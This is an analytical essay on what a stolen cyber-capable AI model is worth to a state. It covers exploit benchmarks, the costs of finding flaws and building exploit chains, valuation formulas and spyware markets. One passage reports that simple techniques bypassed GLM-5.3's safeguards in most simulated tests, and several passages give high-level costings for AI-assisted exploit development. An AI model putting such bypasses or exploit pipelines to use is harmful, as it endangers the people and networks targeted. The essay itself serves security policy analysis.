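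OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent, according to *a year to fix security*, a post on the personal blog jyn.dev. The benchmark gives partial credit for incomplete exploits, so GLM-5.3 didn't necessarily gain full control in 54.4 percent of cases. Now that one model has a perfect score, the benchmark can't measure further improvement among the strongest models. It also can't measure how often they would succeed on new flaws in a phone.

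Models differ more in cost than in ability. Britain's AI Security Institute compared open-weight and closed models on 70 narrow cyber tasks. The open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the closed Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On tasks that both solved reliably, GLM-5.2 cost about $6 per task and Opus 4.6 about $15, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight, cost 28 cents, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

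*GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, from the security company Semgrep, reports a similar difference for one class of website flaw, which lets users reach other people's records. Each genuine flaw cost $0.15 to find with GLM-5.3 and $1.04 with Opus 4.8. Both models scored only about 24 percent on a measure that combines accuracy with completeness. These tasks are much easier than writing a browser exploit, so the prices suggest how much cheaper one model may be than another but don't show what an exploit costs.

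Cheap open-weight models shorten the period in which stolen weights give their holder an advantage. GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques still got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. They also judge that the model can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview can.

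GLM-5.3 may still be weaker than Mythos Preview. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it scored about as well on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability as closed models had six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was released in August, so that would match closed models from January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A state that stole a leading model in late 2026 would therefore have perhaps half a year before it could download a similar one.

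### Exploits scored in money

Smart contracts are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The proceeds of exploiting one can be read from its balance, whereas the price of most other exploits has to be estimated. In 2025 Anthropic, with its fellows programme and the research training programme MATS, built SCONE-bench, a test in which a model has to find a flaw in a smart contract and steal the money in a simulation. The model's score is the total amount it steals.

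In 2026, Cheng and colleagues ran an updated version on 12 contracts that attackers had exploited that year, after the models' training data ended. Each model had eight attempts per contract. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, an average of $2.9 million per contract. The next-best model took about $20 million. Much of the difference came from contracts that other models could not exploit, so the result depends heavily on how much money a few contracts held.

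In the 2025 study, the amount that successive models stole in simulation doubled about every 1.1 months. Since Opus 4.5, it has doubled every 0.7 months. At that rate it would grow about 145,000-fold in a year, but such growth can't last long because contracts hold a limited amount of money.

The $35 million also differs from what a state would earn with the model. Every contract in the test had a flaw that someone had already found, while a real thief would have to search many sound contracts to find a flawed one before rivals did. Selling a large amount of a little-traded currency would then lower its price. Even so, the test measures something close to what a state that steals cryptocurrency wants. A minister's messages have no dollar value to look up, so for a state that wants to read them, an appraiser has to use the number of exploits and their prices.

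### From exploits to chains per year

The following calculation is illustrative and combines results from different tests. Suppose a state repeats the OpenBSD search on other software and spends $20,000 to find 36 flaws, the midpoint of 24 and 48. Checking each flaw takes two hours at $250 an hour, or $18,000 for all 36. Trying to exploit a flaw costs $750, the average Xiao and colleagues spent per Windows flaw, including failures. Trying all 36 adds $27,000, for a total of $65,000.

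If 17.5 percent of the flaws lead to an exploit, as in ExploitGym, the state gets 6.3 exploits on average, at about $10,300 each. At the Windows success rate of 38 percent, each would cost about $4,700. If the other software were as hard to exploit as OpenBSD seems to have been, the state might get none.

Those exploits would still need testing. Suppose an engineer costs $40,000 a month (160 hours at $250), and a chain needs three exploits and one more month of work to join them. Suppose also that the state employs ten engineers, who can tell whether an exploit fits a chain only by testing it. The table uses the $10,300 figure.

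| | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months of testing per exploit | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Exploits that fit a chain | All | One in three | One in three |
| Engineer-months per chain | 4 | 10 | 28 |
| Chains per year | 30 | 12 | 4 |
| Cost per chain | $190,000 | $490,000 | $1.2 million |

In all three cases the engineers account for at least four-fifths of the cost, so cheaper tokens would make little difference, but a model that could take over the testing would greatly increase output. Even with a month of testing, an exploit costs about $50,000. DeSombre Bernsen estimates six to eighteen months of human work, which would cost $240,000 to $720,000 at the same wages.

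The calculation leaves out stealth, upkeep and the cost of using the chains. Its weakest assumption is that results on known flaws and open-source software carry over to new flaws in phones and browsers. Epoch AI's failure with Chrome shows that a state could spend more than the $65,000 in this example on one hard target and get no exploit.

### Output and cost at each stage

The costs below exclude staff time unless otherwise noted in the table. "Unknown" means that these results include no published basis for a figure. A "deployable chain" is a reliable, hard-to-detect chain that works remotely on an up-to-date target.

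| Product | Model and target | Output | Cost each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate report | Mythos Preview, OpenBSD | Several dozen from 1,000 runs | At most $417–$833 |
| Candidate report | Opus 4.6, Firefox | 112 in two weeks | Unknown |
| Confirmed flaw | Opus 4.6, Firefox | 22 in two weeks | $480–$3,450 with checking, on Pesoli and colleagues' assumptions |
| Confirmed flaw | Mythos Preview, Firefox | 271 | Unknown |
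| Working exploit, protections removed | Opus 4.6, Firefox | 2 from several hundred attempts | About $2,000 |
| Working exploit, published fix | Mythos Preview, Windows | 8 from 21 fixes | About $2,000 |
| Working exploit, published fix | GLM-5.3, Firefox | 6 from 6 versions | About $1,000, or over $16,700 with research and set-up |
| Working exploit, published fix | GLM-5.3, Chrome | None | No success for about $100,000 |
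| Working exploit, new flaws | Mythos Preview, Linux | Nearly a dozen | Unknown |
| Deployable chain | Any model, phone or browser | Unknown | Unknown |

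## Calculating a model's value from price and lifespan

There is no standard published method for valuing a cyber-capable model, so this calculation is an illustration, and most of its inputs are uncertain. The estimate for the same model in the same year is $2 billion if every exploit it writes counts at the market price, but $14 million if only the exploits the state needs count.

In the calculation, an "exploit" is a finished product that gives access to one platform, such as a full chain against up-to-date iPhones.

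### What one exploit is worth

An exploit benefits its owner for as long as it works. Let *b* be the benefit in dollars per year, *h* the hazard rate and *r* the discount rate, which measures how much less the state values a benefit for each year it has to wait. After *t* years the exploit still works with probability e^(−*ht*), and a dollar of benefit at that point is worth e^(−*rt*) dollars today. Adding up *b* × e^(−(*r*+*h*)*t*) over all future years gives:

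value of one exploit = *b* / (*r* + *h*)

*Revenue Maximizing Markets for Zero-Day Exploits* (Guo, Hata and Babar, 2020), a theoretical study of how to auction exploits, takes a similar approach. It calculates an exploit's value to a government buyer by adding up the benefit at each moment from when the buyer receives the exploit until the software's maker fixes the flaw.

Governments don't publish *b*, but an exploit's price can be used to estimate it. Suppose a state pays $2 million for an exploit, expects it to last RAND's average of 6.9 years, and discounts the future at 10 percent a year. The hazard rate *h* is 14.5 percent, so *r* + *h* is 24.5 percent, and *b* is 24.5 percent of $2 million, or about $490,000 a year.

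If the average life turns out to be only six months, *h* is 2 and the exploit is worth $490,000 / 2.1, or about $233,000. A state that had paid $2 million for each exploit in its stockpile would have lost 88 percent of what it spent.

### Why a source of replacements can gain value

A state that wants to keep one platform open has to replace each exploit when it stops working, which happens *h* times a year on average. If a model writes the replacements, the state no longer has to buy them. Before running costs, it saves *h* replacements at *b* / (*r* + *h*) each:

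yearly saving per platform = *hb* / (*r* + *h*)

| Average life | Value of one exploit | Replacements per year | Yearly saving per platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | $2 million | 0.145 | $290,000 |
| 2 years | $816,000 | 0.5 | $408,000 |
| 6 months | $233,000 | 2 | $467,000 |

Shorter zero-day lifespans therefore reduce the value of a stockpile but increase the value of a source of replacements. When the average lifespan falls from 6.9 years to six months, the number of replacements needed rises almost fourteenfold, while the value of each one falls by a factor of less than nine.

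The saving cannot exceed *b*, because a state that values access at $490,000 a year would do without it rather than pay more. When exploits are long-lived, the saving is well below *b*, because the exploit the state already owns would keep working for years and the state would rarely need the model to replace it.

This result assumes that brokers cut their prices when exploits don't last as long. If they still charged $2 million for an exploit that lasted six months, keeping access to one platform would cost $4 million a year. A state that valued access at $490,000 would stop buying, but a military unit under orders to keep the access might pay.

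*Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, a RAND study by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, estimated what it would cost the US Marine Corps to always have at least five working cyber capabilities. Most were exploits, and the rest were payloads and implants (tools that maintain access). In the basic plan, the Marines would develop 20 capabilities a year for five years. The study used Zerodium's advertised payouts as the full cost of an exploit, which ranged from $632,500 to $1.9 million depending on complexity.

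The total cost was between $125 million and $375 million over five years. In the scenario with the shortest lifespans and the most complex exploits, the Marines had to develop twice as many capabilities, and the total rose to about $625 million. Shorter lifespans raised the total because each capability still cost the same and the unit could not choose to go without one.

Even the lower total is $5 million a year for each of the five capabilities, about eleven times the highest saving in the table, $467,000. Part of the difference is that the Marines' plan includes implants, which the study assumes cost four times as much as exploits, and often produces more than five working capabilities to avoid ever having fewer than five. Still, the difference suggests that $467,000 may be too low for a buyer that cannot tolerate gaps.

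The study also supports a short life for phone exploits. It estimated that phone flaws were usable for 132 days on average, with a median of 91 days, counting from the last major update before a flaw's discovery to the release of a patch. Attackers had been caught using most of these flaws, so a flaw that a careful service keeps secret would probably last longer.

### Two totals for one year

If a model writes 1,000 exploits in a year and each is worth $2 million, together they are worth $2 billion. That is about 80 times the $25.1 million that the US National Security Agency budgeted for buying vulnerabilities in 2013.

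Now suppose the state already has access to the 30 platforms it cares about, and exploits last six months, so it needs 60 replacements a year. The model saves it $467,000 for each of the 30 platforms, or about $14 million, a little over half the agency's 2013 budget.

Part of the gap between the two totals comes from lifespan. If each exploit lasts six months, the 1,000 exploits are worth $233 million, even when the state has a separate use for each one.

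Most of the remaining gap comes from duplication. A second exploit against the same platform is useful only after the first has stopped working, and by then it may have stopped working too. With six-month lives, the first exploit is worth $233,000 and the second adds $114,000. If the state spread the 1,000 exploits evenly over its 30 platforms, it would have about 33 for each, and its access to a platform would last about two years on average. Access to all 30 would be worth about $27 million. The first exploit for each platform would account for $7 million, and the others would add about $21,000 each.

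A state that starts with no access would gain more, because the model would also save it the cost of the first purchase for each platform. That adds $7 million if exploits last six months and $60 million if they last 6.9 years. For this state, the model is worth more in the first year if exploits last longer.

The $2 billion figure would be the better estimate only if the state could sell the exploits or had hundreds of separate platforms to attack. Few buyers could pay for a thousand exploits at $2 million each, so the price would fall. Pesoli and colleagues leave supply, demand and market clearing out of their cost model, so it can't be used to estimate how far.

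### Subtracting the running costs

The earlier illustration put the cost of a finished chain at $190,000, $490,000 or $1.2 million. The next table subtracts these costs from the yearly saving on 30 platforms.

| Average life | Saving before costs | Net at $190,000 per chain | Net at $490,000 | Net at $1.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 years | $8.7 million | $7.9 million | $6.6 million | $3.5 million |
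| 2 years | $12.2 million | $9.4 million | $4.9 million | Loss of $5.8 million |
| 6 months | $14 million | $2.6 million | Loss of $15.4 million | Loss of $58 million |

If exploit chains last six months, the model saves money only at the lowest cost. The state would need 60 chains a year, each worth $233,000, but at the middle cost it would spend $490,000 on each. It would also need 50 engineers. The model is worth nothing at any cost where it would lose money, because a sensible government would not run it.

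Shorter exploit lifespans therefore raise a model's value only while it can write replacements cheaply. If *c* is the cost of a replacement, the net saving is *h* × (*b* / (*r* + *h*) − *c*). When a replacement costs $190,000, the saving is highest if exploits last about two and a half years. At $490,000, it is highest if they last about four and a half years. If the model took over nearly all the testing and a finished chain cost $10,000, the saving would be highest at about six months.

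These costs leave out maintenance. *What Is a Bug Worth?* estimates that on the best-defended targets, maintenance costs more than discovery and development combined within 12 to 18 months of an exploit chain's first use. If one engineer at $40,000 a month could maintain four exploits, maintenance on 30 platforms would cost $3.6 million a year, which is more than the $2.6 million saving in the six-month case.

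A state with stolen weights must also pay for computers to run them. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national facility would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, which is more than any saving in the table. Such a facility would make sense only if the state also used the model for other work.

### How the model itself loses value

The model stops saving the state money once the state could get the same ability for free. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, put the gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

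The lower figure comes from short tasks and the higher one from simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI treats the higher figure as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of those simulations. Neither test measures whether a model can write an exploit chain for a phone. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the recent jumps in ability seen in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

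The formula for an exploit also works for the model. Let *A* be the yearly saving and *g* the rate at which the model's advantage ends, so that an average lead of six months gives *g* = 2:

value of the model = *A* / (*r* + *g*)

With a saving of $14 million a year before running costs, the model is worth:

- $4.5 million if the lead lasts four months on average
- $6.7 million if it lasts six months
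- $7.7 million if it lasts seven months
- $12.7 million if it lasts a year

Even the best case in the previous table, $9.4 million a year, is worth only about $4.5 million after running costs if the lead lasts six months. The thief also needs time to set up the model and train staff to use it, and three months of preparation would use up half of that lead.

The state could write spare exploits while it has the model and use them later. A spare is worth $114,000 for a platform where exploits last six months, and about $740,000 where they last 6.9 years. Stockpiling is therefore most valuable for long-lived exploits. It also suits a state that uses the developer's service and could suddenly lose access, as foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did in June 2026. A state that expects to download an equally good model in six months has less reason to stockpile, because it could write replacements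 then.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table starts from the $14 million saving, before running costs and with exploits that last six months. Each row changes one input.

| Input | Change | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 5% or 20% instead of 10% | $11.4 million or $18.8 million |
| Actual life of an exploit | 6.9 years instead of 6 months | $8.7 million |
| Platforms the state needs | 10 or 100 instead of 30 | $4.7 million or $46.7 million |
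| Price of an exploit | $900,000 or $9 million instead of $2 million | $6.3 million or $63 million |
| Life the buyer expected when it paid $2 million | 1 year instead of 6.9 | $63 million |
| Response of brokers to shorter lives | Price stays at $2 million and the state still buys | $120 million |
| What counts | All 1,000 exploits at $2 million | $2 billion |

Whether we count the exploits the model produces or the exploits the state needs changes the answer by a factor of about 140, far more than any other row in the table. Anyone who quotes a value for a cyber-capable model should therefore first say how many exploits the state would use.

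The lifespan the buyer expected matters more than the actual lifespan. RAND's 6.9 years is an average for single exploits, and the buyer of a phone chain may expect much less. If the buyer paid $2 million expecting one year of access, that year must be worth about $2.2 million to the buyer. No documented sale shows how long the buyer expected access to last, so *b* could easily be four times higher than $490,000.

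A higher discount rate increases the saving because the price is fixed at $2 million, and a buyer who cares less about later years must be getting more from each year to justify paying it.

Price ranges may suit this market better than single figures. An interactive version of *What Is a Bug Worth?* lets users adjust inputs such as the rediscovery rate and maintenance cost, then shows a range of prices. In its creator's test, the ranges contained only nine of 15 documented sale prices, and the creator then made changes meant to raise that to 13. A model's value is even harder to estimate, because it depends on those prices and on several other uncertain figures.

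### What the formulas assume

**Constant hazard.** The formulas use one hazard rate for exploits of every age, although RAND's exploits died about twice as fast in their first year as they did later. Using separate rates for the two periods lowers *b* only slightly, from $490,000 to about $477,000. The effect on individual exploits is larger. An exploit that had survived its first year would be worth about $2.2 million, rather than the $2 million the constant-hazard formula gives.

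A steeper decline in the hazard rate would matter more. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) studies when attackers start to exploit publicly known flaws, not when secret exploits die, and finds that a constant rate fits poorly. At the steep end of its recommended range, the rate on day 90 is about a tenth of the rate on day 1. If secret exploits followed a similar pattern, many would die within weeks and a few would last for years, so the average lifespan would be a poor guide to how many replacements a state needed in the first months.

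The formulas also assume that exploits fail independently of one another. But a new AI tool at Apple or Google might, in a single month, uncover many of the flaws that a state's exploits rely on. The average number of replacements per year could stay the same, but the state would need many of them at once. At the middle output in the earlier illustration, ten engineers produce 12 chains a year, so they would need two and a half years to restore access to 30 platforms. Spares would also help less, because the same repair might disable both an exploit and its spare.

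The value of *b* assumes that the buyer paid exactly what the exploit was worth to it. In Guo and colleagues' model, a buyer never pays more than it thinks the exploit is worth and may pay less, so the price is only a minimum estimate of that worth. If the seller also supplied other governments, one buyer's payment was only part of what the seller earned from the exploit.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) values a criminal attack without using market prices. It multiplies the profit from each victim by the number of victims, then subtracts the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. A state could do the same if it could put a dollar value on each target. The result would show that an exploit used against 50 people is worth more than one used against two, a difference that doesn't appear in a calculation based on the purchase price.

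Guo and colleagues assume that an exploit becomes worthless to a government as soon as the software's maker learns of the flaw, and the formulas here are based on the same assumption. But DeSombre Bernsen finds that China extends the life of exploits by continuing to use them as N-days. If a disclosed exploit still yielded a fifth of its former benefit for a year on average, an exploit that lasts six months before disclosure would be worth about $318,000 instead of $233,000. This would add less than 3 percent to the value of an exploit that lasts 6.9 years.

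### Using an exploit now or saving it

The formulas also treat the benefit as the same every year, but a state's need for access varies, and each use may expose the exploit. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) presents a mathematical model of when to use an exploit and when to save it.

They describe an exploit by two probabilities. Persistence (*P*) is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner doesn't use it this year, and Stealth (*S*) is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner does. Each year the owner learns the current stakes, meaning how much it would gain by using the exploit now, but knows only the odds of what the stakes will be in later years. It picks a Threshold (*T*) and uses the exploit whenever the stakes are at least that high.

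Let *q* be the chance that the stakes reach the Threshold in a given year, *G* the average gain when they do, and *w* the value today of a dollar next year. The exploit's value *V* is then:

*V* = *q* × (*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *q*) × *wPV*

The first part covers years when the owner uses the exploit, gets the gain and keeps the exploit with probability *S*. The second covers years when the owner waits and keeps it with probability *P*. Solving for *V* gives:

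*V* = *qG* / (1 − *wP* + *qw*(*P* − *S*))

In their main example, the stakes each year are the roll of a die, from 1 to 6, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. Using the exploit halves its chance of surviving the year, so if an unused exploit's chance (Persistence) is 0.9, a used one's (Stealth) is 0.45. An owner who uses the exploit on a roll of 3 or more does so in two-thirds of years and gains 4.5 on average each time, or 3 per year overall. Under this policy, the exploit's average chance of surviving a year is 0.6, which discounting reduces to 0.54. The exploit is therefore worth 3 / (1 − 0.54), or about 6.5.

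The next table gives their results for three levels of Persistence. If the hazard is constant, these levels correspond to average unused lives of about five months, two years and nine and a half years, which are close to the short, middle and long lives used earlier.

| When the owner uses the exploit | Persistence 0.1 | Persistence 0.6 | Persistence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 3.66 | 4.79 | 5.88 |
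| On a roll of 2 or more | 3.52 | 4.87 | 6.32 |
| On a roll of 3 or more | 3.19 | 4.69 | 6.52 |
| Only on a 6 | 1.09 | 1.98 | 3.88 |

The owner of a short-lived exploit should use it at once, because waiting for stakes of 6 would lose 70 percent of its value. The owner of a long-lived exploit gains 11 percent by not using it when the stakes are lowest. The simple formula, *b* / (*r* + *h*), corresponds to using the exploit every year, so it slightly undervalues a long-lived exploit whose owner is patient.

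Saving an exploit adds more value when a few events matter far more than the rest. Axelrod and Iliev also consider stakes that double with each number on the die, from 1 to 32. With Persistence at 0.9, their equation gives a value of 17.6 for using the exploit every year and 24.6 for saving it for a roll of 5 or 6, a gain of about 40 percent. An exploit kept for a war or a hostage crisis could therefore be worth much more than its average yearly use suggests.

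Stealth has the opposite effect on timing, since an owner who can use an exploit repeatedly has less reason to wait. With Persistence fixed at 0.8, raising Stealth from 0.1 to 0.8 nearly triples the exploit's value, from 4.29 to 12.5, and the best policy changes from waiting for a 3 to using the exploit every year. *Incorporating Perishability and Obsolescence into Cyberweapon Scheduling* (Lidestri, 2022) describes the same conflict between the risk that someone patches the flaw before the exploit is used, making it obsolete, and the risk that the exploit perishes soon after use.

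Axelrod and Iliev apply their model to Stuxnet, the worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Stuxnet relied on four zero-days, so its Persistence was probably low. It was also hidden well enough to avoid detection for 17 months, and the stakes were high, so under their model the best choice was to use it immediately, as the attackers apparently did. A counterexample is China's decision in 2010 to stop exporting rare-earth metals during a dispute with Japan over a detained ship's captain. Japan released the captain, but importing countries then invested in other suppliers, and China lost a threat it could have saved for a bigger dispute.

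These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because Axelrod and Iliev estimated Persistence, Stealth and stakes after they knew what had happened.

A cyber-capable model changes the decision because its owner can replace an exploit after using it. If a replacement is cheap and quick, the owner does best to use exploits even when the stakes are low. In the first die example, the owner of an exploit with Persistence of 0.9 would go from using it in two-thirds of years to using it every year, and the average yearly gain would rise by about 17 percent, from 3 to 3.5. This increase is in addition to the money the model saves the state on replacements.

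The advantage shrinks as other people get similar models. Axelrod and Iliev predicted in 2014 that if more effort went into finding flaws, each exploit's Persistence would fall and owners would use exploits sooner. They also expected prices to fall, because there would be more exploits and each would last for less time. If cyber-capable models lower prices in this way, a $2 million price from before they existed is too high for the exploits they write.

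## Why market price differs from value to a state

The $2 billion and $14 million estimates both start from a price of $2 million per exploit. That price would fall if a model's owner tried to sell a thousand exploits. It may also be far below what an exploit is worth to a state that uses it to read an enemy's plans. But the model's weights may be worth much less than the exploits they produce, because a state usually has other ways to reach the same targets.

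### The size of the market

Someone selling 1,000 exploits at $2 million each would need buyers with $2 billion to spend, and brokers have far less. *Confirmed Historical Prices* reports that Zerodium spent $1 million to $3 million a month around 2019, which would have bought 6 to 18 exploits a year at that price. Crowdfense's $30 million budget would buy 15.

Companies that sell spyware take in more. NSO Group's revenue rose from about $40 million in 2013 to about $243 million in 2020, according to the same compilation. Paragon, an Israeli competitor, has merged with the American company REDLattice. The two earned $267 million in the year to June 2026, up 29 percent (Smalley, 2026, *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year*). Paragon accounts for 85 percent of that, or about $227 million (גלעד, 2026, *חברת הסייבר ההתקפי שהקימו אהוד ברק ובכירי 8200 יוצאת לוול סטריט*,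 in the Israeli newspaper *Globes*).

DeSombre Bernsen cites a 2024 Atlantic Council count of 49 commercial vendors of hacking tools. If the other 47 averaged $20 million a year, an invented figure, all 49 would take in about $1.4 billion. An informal guess from an online discussion is that total demand for zero-days is a couple of billion dollars. That amount is plausible for the whole trade, but probably too high for exploits alone, since vendors' revenue also pays for spyware, support and staff. Neither figure includes what governments spend on their own hackers.

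The number of exploits in use also seems small. Pesoli and colleagues note that Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025. Google warns that its count may be incomplete, and a careful intelligence service would try to keep its exploits from being detected. Still, a model that wrote 1,000 exploits in a year would produce about eleven times as many as Google counted.

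### What a thousand more exploits would do to the price

How far the price would fall depends on how many more exploits governments would buy at lower prices. Economists measure this response by the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If the elasticity *E* is constant and supply grows elevenfold, the price is multiplied by 11^(−1/*E*).

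Suppose buyers currently take 100 exploits a year at $2 million each, and one seller offers 1,000 more.

| Elasticity | New price | Revenue from the extra 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $16,500 | $16.5 million |
| 1 | $182,000 | $182 million |
| 2 | $603,000 | $603 million |

These inputs are invented, and no one has published a measurement of the elasticity. An elasticity of 1 describes agencies with fixed budgets, which spend the same total whatever the price. Even with an elasticity of 2, the seller would earn less than a third of the $2 billion.

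A state that keeps its exploits for its own use doesn't push the price down by selling them. But if other people's models made exploits cheaper, the state could buy replacements for less, so its own model would save it less money. At $182,000 per exploit instead of $2 million, the yearly saving would fall from $14 million to about $1.3 million.

### Whether AI is making exploits cheaper

AI has lowered the cost of finding some flaws. The security company Xint, which sells AI tools for finding flaws, asked seven publicly available models to find a serious flaw in Chrome's V8 engine that was not in their training data. According to Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, the flaw was out of reach in May 2026, cost $43 to find in July and about $4 in September. The test covered a single flaw that Xint already knew was there, so a real search would cost more.

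Complete exploit chains may be getting cheaper too. The security company XBOW used a public OpenAI model to combine three Chrome bugs into a chain that ran code on Windows, in six days. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reports that Google has fixed all three bugs. Epoch AI had spent about $100,000 on Chrome without success, so the choice of model and the skill of the people directing it seem to matter a great deal.

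Vlcek argues that the most valuable exploits will nevertheless become more expensive. When everyone puts similar questions to the same few models, they find the same flaws, which software makers soon fix, so those flaws are worth almost nothing to an attacker. A flaw that only one party can find keeps its value, and each new model makes such flaws rarer. As evidence, Vlcek cites top advertised prices of $1.5 million in 2016, $2.5 million in 2019 and $7 million to $9 million today.

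Vlcek writes for AISLE, which sells tools for finding flaws, so the company has an interest in persuading customers that finding them is still hard and valuable. The price series also compares different products from different brokers. Zerodium advertised the first two prices, for an iPhone chain and then an Android chain. Crowdfense advertised the $9 million price for a text-message chain in 2024, when AI models could not yet write exploits of this kind. Because these prices rose before 2025, they can't show how AI has affected the market since.

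The argument about shared models doesn't depend on those prices. Vlcek reports that different AI tools run on the same code had findings that barely overlapped. If that is generally true, a state that searches in its own way could still find flaws that others haven't found. But Vlcek gives no figures for the overlap.

Pesoli and colleagues predict that prices will separate by product, with unconfirmed reports becoming cheaper, software makers paying a premium for reports with a tested repair, and finished exploit chains remaining a distinct and expensive product. One of the researchers works full-time at Bynario, which also uses AI to find flaws. Google's decision to cut its basic Chrome bounty while keeping the maximum for a full chain fits the prediction. But the prediction assumes that chains will remain hard to build, which XBOW's six-day chain gives reason to doubt.

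Criminal markets show that a large supply of ordinary exploits may have little effect on the price of a phone exploit chain. The Russian security company BI.ZONE studied advertisements for exploits on underground sites between January and October 2026. Microsoft products made up 32 percent of the offers and WordPress, mostly third-party plug-ins, made up 15 percent, according to *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day* (Antipov, 2026). Antipov names no phone operating system among the products. Some deals closed in under six hours, so either buyers still compete for certain exploits or sellers price them too low.

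D'Antoine, who proposed the term "half-day", expects the market to swing between too many exploits and too few, depending on the software, the type of exploit and the best open model available at the time. Some buyers may stop purchasing because they think a model can make everything they need. An exploit's price in January could therefore be a poor estimate of the cost of replacing it in June.

There is strong evidence that flaws any good model can find have lost value. For exclusive phone exploit chains, there are too few documented sales since 2025 to tell whether AI has changed the price.

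### What governments pay for access

A government that buys spyware is paying for access to people's phones, so spyware prices reflect what it wants more closely than exploit prices do. *Confirmed Historical Prices* reproduces a leaked NSO price list from 2016, in which installation cost $500,000 and access to ten iPhones or Android phones cost $650,000, or $115,000 per phone including installation. Another hundred phones cost $800,000, or $8,000 each.

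A customer could therefore monitor 110 phones for $1.95 million, about the price of one exploit in the earlier calculations. NSO could charge so little because it spread the cost of its exploits over many customers. In return, customers accepted the risk that one careless government would expose an exploit they all relied on.

Intellexa, the company behind the Predator spyware, offered a €16 million package that allowed unlimited infections but only ten monitored phones at a time. In leaked proposals, it charged €3 million more for spyware that survives a restart and €1.2 million for use in five more countries. A state with its own exploit chain could decide how many phones to monitor and where, but it would have to build and maintain the rest of the package itself.

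The Mexican government has said it spent $61 million on NSO's spyware between 2011 and 2018, or about $7.6 million a year. Its agencies thought the access was worth at least that much.

The price of a hack can be far below its value to the state that buys it. i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor whose files leaked in 2024, charged $55,000 for breaking into Vietnam's economy ministry, according to the same compilation. Knowing another government's position before a trade negotiation could be worth many times that. i-Soon could not charge close to that value if other contractors would do the same work for less.

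A state can also lose by using an exploit. *What Is a Bug Worth?* argues that a flaw is worth what a particular buyer expects to gain from access, minus the costs and risks, and has no intrinsic price. When a target discovers an attack, the exploit may reveal who was behind it, help defenders block similar tools and cause a diplomatic dispute. A state anxious to avoid such a dispute may value an exploit below its market price.

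### What companies pay for exploit teams

A company that writes exploits is like a model in that a buyer pays for what it will produce. In 2018 the defence contractor L3 agreed to buy two such companies, Azimuth Security and Linchpin Labs, for about $200 million, plus up to $32 million in shares if sales grew. They became Trenchant, the division from which Peter Williams later stole exploits. L3 expected the two companies to add $65 million in sales in 2019, according to L3 Technologies' *L3 Strengthens Intelligence Collection and Surveillance Capabilities With Cyber Acquisitions*. *Confirmed Historical Prices* lists the maximum price as $313 million, but that figure is in Australian dollars and equals about US$232 million.

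L3 paid about seven times the yearly earnings it expected before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, so it expected about $29 million a year. In the formula for a model's value, *A* / (*r* + *g*), that multiple implies that *r* + *g* is about 14 percent. With a discount rate of 10 percent, L3 was in effect expecting the earnings to fall by only 4 percent a year.

A model that produced the same $29 million a year but kept its lead for only six months on average would be worth about $14 million, roughly a fifteenth of what L3 paid. L3 also got researchers, government customers and years of experience, which a state would not get by stealing a model's weights. L3 set money aside to persuade employees to stay.

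Paragon's price has risen even as AI models have learned to write exploits. The American investment firm AE Industrial Partners bought Paragon in 2024. According to The Record, Israeli newspapers put the initial payment at either $450 million or $500 million but agreed that the total could reach $900 million. Globes' *Cyberattack co Paragon agrees SPAC merger at $1.25b valuation* (2026) gives that maximum as the sale price. *Israeli cyber company Paragon to go public through Nasdaq SPAC merger* (Orbach, 2026) reports that Paragon and REDLattice agreed in September 2026 to go public at a valuation of $1.25 billion. That is 4.7 times their combined revenue, compared with about three times expected sales for Azimuth and Linchpin.

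Investors evidently don't expect AI to destroy this business soon. But the valuation is compatible with a fall in exploit prices, because Paragon sells a complete service and cheaper exploits would lower its costs. The valuation also includes REDLattice's other work for military and police customers.

Expertise alone doesn't guarantee a company a high price. *Confirmed Historical Prices* reports that Hacking Team, whose emails had leaked in 2015, sold for one euro in 2019. Investors value these companies by what customers will pay them, so takeover prices leave out any value a government gets beyond what it pays.

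### Cheap exploits for valuable networks

The difference between price and usefulness is clearest in edge devices such as firewalls and VPN gateways. Crowdfense offers up to $100,000 for an exploit that runs code remotely on a Cisco or Fortinet device, at most a fiftieth of what it offers for an iPhone exploit chain. *Edge Under Siege*, from Trend Micro's business-security unit, TrendAI, argues that edge-device flaws are underpriced for the access they give.

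TrendAI's main example is Ivanti Connect Secure, a VPN gateway with about 33,000 installations, mostly in companies and governments. It connects directly to the directory that controls an organisation's user accounts. In one campaign, attackers stole login details from the gateway and used them to become administrators of the whole network. Exploiting one phone usually gives access to only one person's data.

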